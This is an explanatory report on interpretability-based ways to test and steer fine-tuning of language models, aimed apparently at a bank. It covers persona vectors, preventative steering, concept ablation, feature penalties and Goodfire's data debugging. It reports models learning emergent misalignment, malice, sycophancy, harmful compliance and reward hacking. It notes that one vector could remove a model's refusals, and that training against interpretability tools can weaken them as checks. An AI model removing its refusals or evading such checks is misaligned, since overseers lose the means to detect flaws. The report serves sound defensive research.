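For 300 conversations without a failure, the upper limit p is about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that answers a million questions a year could fail 10,000 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. The limit applies only to the kind of failure she checked for and to customers who write like those in the test. Forecasts of side effects can help her decide what to check, but she still has to run the check.

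A prompt needs the same tests as an edit, even though an auditor can read it. When Brennan and Cheong prompted one model with different character descriptions, the facts stayed correct but the completeness of the answers changed. Asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the character described as an advanced physics student mentioned that computers can give a slightly different result. That difference would be hard to predict from the descriptions alone. A bank's assistant could similarly state a fee correctly but leave out an exception.

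### What do the EU's rules require?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document, among other things, how it was trained and tested. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company does become a provider, its duties cover only the modification.

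Both fine-tuning and editing would keep the bank far below that limit. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. The bank's fine-tuning run on 4 million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷, less than a millionth of the limit. Computing a difference of means from 500 examples of 500 tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁵. A regulator probably wouldn't count the training of an SAE, but even those 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations would be only about one five-thousandth of the limit.

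The test therefore measures the effort that goes into an edit, not how the edit changes the model's behavior. An engineer could remove a model's refusals with one vector and stay far below the threshold. Because the Commission calls the test indicative, such an edit might still prompt a regulator to look more closely, but this is an inference from the wording.

Other duties depend on how a system is used. Assessing a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk under the Act, while answering questions about accounts and fees normally doesn't. The bank's assistant mainly has to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine.

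The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The bank's lawyers should confirm the date in the amended Act before planning around it.

The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe how the provider used or modified any pre-trained model, the main design choices and assumptions, the test methods and measures, the foreseeable risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also include dated and signed test reports. A list of the edited features and the strength of each edit would describe the modification concisely, but it would add almost nothing to the test reports or the account of risks. The bank would have to produce those in the same way for a prompt or a fine-tuned model.

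The compute test would not exempt the bank if it turned its assistant into a tool that decides who gets a loan. The bank would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it had changed only the prompt.

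## Can knowledge of a model's internals make fine-tuning safer instead of replacing it?

A company can also fine-tune a model and use the model's internal features to choose the training examples, guide the training or check what the model learned. The bank might search its 4,000 example conversations for flattery before training on them, or stop the model from learning flattery while it learns formality. Either would give the bank some control over which changes fine-tuning makes.

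### Persona vectors

Anthropic's researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a difference of means that software builds from a written description of a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the method needs nothing but the description. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the steps:

1. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, with an instruction to show it.
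2. It answers again with an instruction to show the opposite.
3. A second model discards answers that don't follow their instruction.
4. The software runs the bank's model on both sets of answers and computes the difference of means.

To predict what a dataset will teach, engineers compare each example answer y with the answer y₀ that the untrained model gives to the same question:

projection difference = average of (h(y) − h(y₀)) · v

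Here h is the average activation over an answer and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the bank's examples average 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 2, the difference is 3, and training will probably make the model more sycophantic. Engineers can compute the same difference for a single conversation to decide whether to remove it from the training data.

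#### Adding the unwanted trait

The other use of persona vectors is to add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during training and stop once the model is in use. For example, a model trained on flattering examples normally has to become more flattering to match them. If the vector already supplies the flattery, the weights need to change less in that direction. Anthropic calls this preventative steering and reported little or no loss on MMLU.

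Grant and colleagues tested the steering by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious answers. An AI judge then scored the model's malice from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a steering strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. With milder training data, a strength of 2 cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

Steering also made it harder for the model to learn harmless traits from the same examples. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals, but training with a steering strength of 2 produced 50.8%. Higher strengths blocked the capitals as well as the malice. If the bank's examples are both formal and flattering, steering against flattery might also make the model learn less of the formality.

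The method also did little to reduce made-up facts, which matter more to a bank than malice does. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, and it hardly changed in a smaller Qwen model.

Inoculation prompting, which uses text to ask for the unwanted trait during training, is an obvious alternative because it requires no access to the model's internals. When Grant and colleagues set both methods to have about the same effect on the capitals, the malice score was 31.6 with inoculation and 33.3 with steering. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, inoculation did far better, scoring 0.9 compared with 55.8 for steering. Steering had a clear advantage only when the model was already malicious before training, so a company that starts from a well-behaved model has less need for it.

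#### The wrong sign

Steering a model away from an unwanted trait during training can make the trait stronger. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered two Qwen models away from a "misaligned persona" while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Steering in random directions caused no increase. A likely explanation is that training had to push the models harder towards the persona to match the examples, and the effect of that push remained once the steering stopped.

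### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction instead of adding one. At each training step, the software subtracts the part of the activation that lies along that direction, much as Li and Kasneci did with a steering vector. The model has to learn the task without using the concept that the direction represents. The subtraction stops after training. Casademunt and colleagues chose the directions by interpreting SAE features or the main directions in which activations varied. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

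The method was less successful on another side effect. Models trained on one narrow subject tend to carry a bias toward it into unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried to prevent this by ablating a direction at the middle layer. The bias fell modestly, but much of it remained in every model.

#### Penalising chosen features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalise the model for strengthening particular SAE features, rather than editing its activations. To choose these features, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad financial advice to produce a misaligned copy, and found the features whose activity had changed most. They then tested each one by steering with it, and kept 20 that could both make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned copy behave better.

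Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = training loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's value in the model being trained, z₀ is its value in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that rises from 2 to 5 adds 9 to the sum, while one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing. For features that misalignment weakens, the software penalises a fall instead.

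Ordinary training made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% and a strong one to 2.8%, but 12% of answers under the strong penalty were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised layer largely avoided this. The same 20 features also worked for other training data, such as bad legal and career advice. Across six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by 4.14%.

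That task was to give bad advice, so the model kept the narrow behaviour without the broader one. In this comparison, the penalty gave a better balance than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their features, so a company that uses the same Llama model does not have to search for them.

These results come from one pass through the data, but the bank's cost estimate assumes two. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. The model had apparently learned to use other directions in the same layer, with the same effect. Penalising those directions as well kept misalignment lower.

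### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Goodfire has developed a method for finding changes that nobody thought to look for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They mainly used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs from the research institute Ai2, which develops the open Olmo models. The main version of the method has four steps:

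1. Run an SAE on both answers in every pair.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, and group pairs whose answers cover similar subjects.
3. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep results that have the same sign in both halves of the data, and rank them by size.

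Suppose features for refusing appear in 20% of the preferred answers to requests for crime stories and 60% of the rejected ones, a difference of −40 points. If the difference elsewhere is −5 points, subtracting it leaves −35, so training should make the model refuse requests for crime stories less often.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data and measured how its features changed. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in those changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. These changes are harder to predict because one kind of prompt may make up only 0.1% of the data.

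The method found that training on Dolci taught models to comply with harmful requests, especially when the request was presented as fiction. It also found odder behaviors. Goodfire's June 2026 post *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one model that began to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions and another that gave invented web links on sensitive subjects. Another group of examples rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 points out that researchers would know to test for harmful compliance, but not for a reward like this.

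#### Fixing the data or the reward

Bhalla and colleagues tried four fixes: removing the responsible examples or words, inoculation prompting, steering during training, and reward shaping. In reward shaping, the software lowers an answer's reward r according to how strongly the answer shows an unwanted concept, s:

r′ = r − λs

With a reward of 2, a concept score of 3 and a λ of 0.5, the new reward is 0.5.

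To test the fixes on a known problem, the researchers rewrote 5% of the data to contain an unwanted trait, such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. On one set of prompts, the model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers. The fixes greatly reduced most of these traits, although removing individual words worked poorly for traits that were spread throughout the text.

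Real problems were harder to fix, so Goodfire's method is better at finding problems than at fixing them. In tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting brought no consistent improvement. For four problems tied to particular kinds of prompt, including the physics flattery, the best fix helped on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant.

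Fixes can also have side effects. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually produced fewer tables and emojis too. SAE features were more selective than the alternatives but removed less of the formatting they targeted.

A company can strengthen a trait it wants by reversing the sign of reward shaping. Bhalla and colleagues made a model more playful this way, but its general ability fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the shaping. They report that the same approach can adjust formality, so it may suit the bank.

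In another study, Goodfire trained a simple classifier on activations to find examples that taught Olmo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%. The second result suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

Both studies relied on training data that Ai2 published. The bank can inspect its own examples in the same way, but not its vendor's training data. The bank's examples contain only one answer per question, but Bhalla and colleagues built a variant of their method for unpaired data and used it to find more of the fan fiction.

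### A trainable component made of features

Engineers can also restrict training so that everything the model learns has to pass through SAE features. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze a model and its SAE and trained a small component at one layer. For each feature, the component computes a number a from the current activation and compares it with a learned threshold τ:

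change = sign(a) × max(|a| − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, an a of 0.7 raises the feature by 0.2, an a of −0.9 lowers it by 0.4, and an a of 0.3 leaves it unchanged. The SAE's decoder turns these changes into a vector, which the software adds to the activation. Anyone can then read what the component learned as a list of labelled features.

The researchers trained the component on preference data in two Gemma 2 models. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of active features that concerned style, such as punctuation and formatting, rose by 256%, while the share that concerned honesty, ethics or safety fell by 54%. When the researchers switched off parts of the component, they found that style features mattered about six times as much per feature for matching the preferences, so the component had mostly learned that people prefer well-presented answers.

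The resulting model was useless as an assistant. Its score in school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, while an ordinary fine-tuned version scored 78%. Its win rate in comparisons with a reference model's answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Retraining without the style features raised the mathematics score to only 19% and the win rate to only 5.6%.

Ferrao and colleagues describe the component as a diagnostic tool rather than a competitor to fine-tuning. The bank could train one on its examples, read the list of features it changes, and discard it before fine-tuning in the usual way. Reading the list would take time, because the component changed an average of 58 features at each token in the larger model. The fine-tuned model may also learn something different from the same examples, because ordinary fine-tuning can alter every layer.

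### Goodfire's plan for designing training

In February 2026, the month it deprecated its steering interface, Goodfire published Thomas McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, on what it calls "intentional design". The aim is to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to see what the model is about to learn and intervene before it does.

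His example is a text that solves mathematics problems in pirate speech. Breaking the training signal down by SAE feature shows that the model would learn both the mathematics and the pirate speech. An engineer, or another model following written principles, could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate speech.

McGrath argues that such methods must not "fight" the training process. If engineers only remove the pirate direction from the signal, the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Two of the experiments above support this argument. Misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training against a fixed set of features. When Grant and colleagues removed the malice direction from the training signal, the malice score after one pass hardly changed, from 90.0 to 89.6.

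McGrath describes work on made-up facts in which the output of a classifier that reads activations is used as a reward. The classifier reads a frozen copy of the model, so training can't improve the reward just by changing how the model represents its errors. He reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training.

Using these tools in training could make them less trustworthy as tests. McGrath suggests training with lightweight tools, such as SAEs, and testing with different, more thorough ones, though he calls such solutions hypothetical. By the same principle, if the bank's engineers train against a sycophancy vector, the compliance officer should check for sycophancy another way, such as by reading the model's answers to customers who are wrong about a fee.

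The programme is still at an early stage. McGrath writes that current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours, while complex ones remain a long-term goal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) described classifiers that detect when a model is cheating on a task. At that time, Goodfire was still researching how to use them to stop models from learning to cheat. It is building its tools for inspecting training data into a product called Silico, which it offered for early access in June.

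### What would the bank need?

Every method based on features or vectors requires access to the model's activations, and most also require control of the training process. A bank that fine-tunes a closed model through a vendor has neither. It could screen its training examples with a small open-weight model before uploading them, but it would be predicting their effect on the small model rather than on the vendor's.

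Persona vectors and concept ablation also protect only against problems that somebody has already identified. If the bank checks only for flattery and made-up facts, it will miss a political slant. Goodfire's method can reveal an unexpected problem, but only if the SAE has features for it and somebody reads the results and recognises it.

The computation costs little. Running the bank's 4,000 conversations of 500 tokens each through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than two minutes on an H100. Generating the model's own answers for comparison takes longer. But the bank still has to write its examples, which accounted for $16,000 of its fine-tuning budget, and now also has to build and check the vectors. If a prompt already produces the right tone, the bank doesn't need to fine-tune and has no reason to pay for the examples or the vectors.

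The approach is most useful to a company that has decided to fine-tune and knows which side effect to expect. For example, a company that wants a warm assistant could add a sycophancy vector during training and test whether the model still corrects customers' mistakes. None of these studies tried this, but warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate, and the experiment with capital letters suggests that the model might also learn less warmth.
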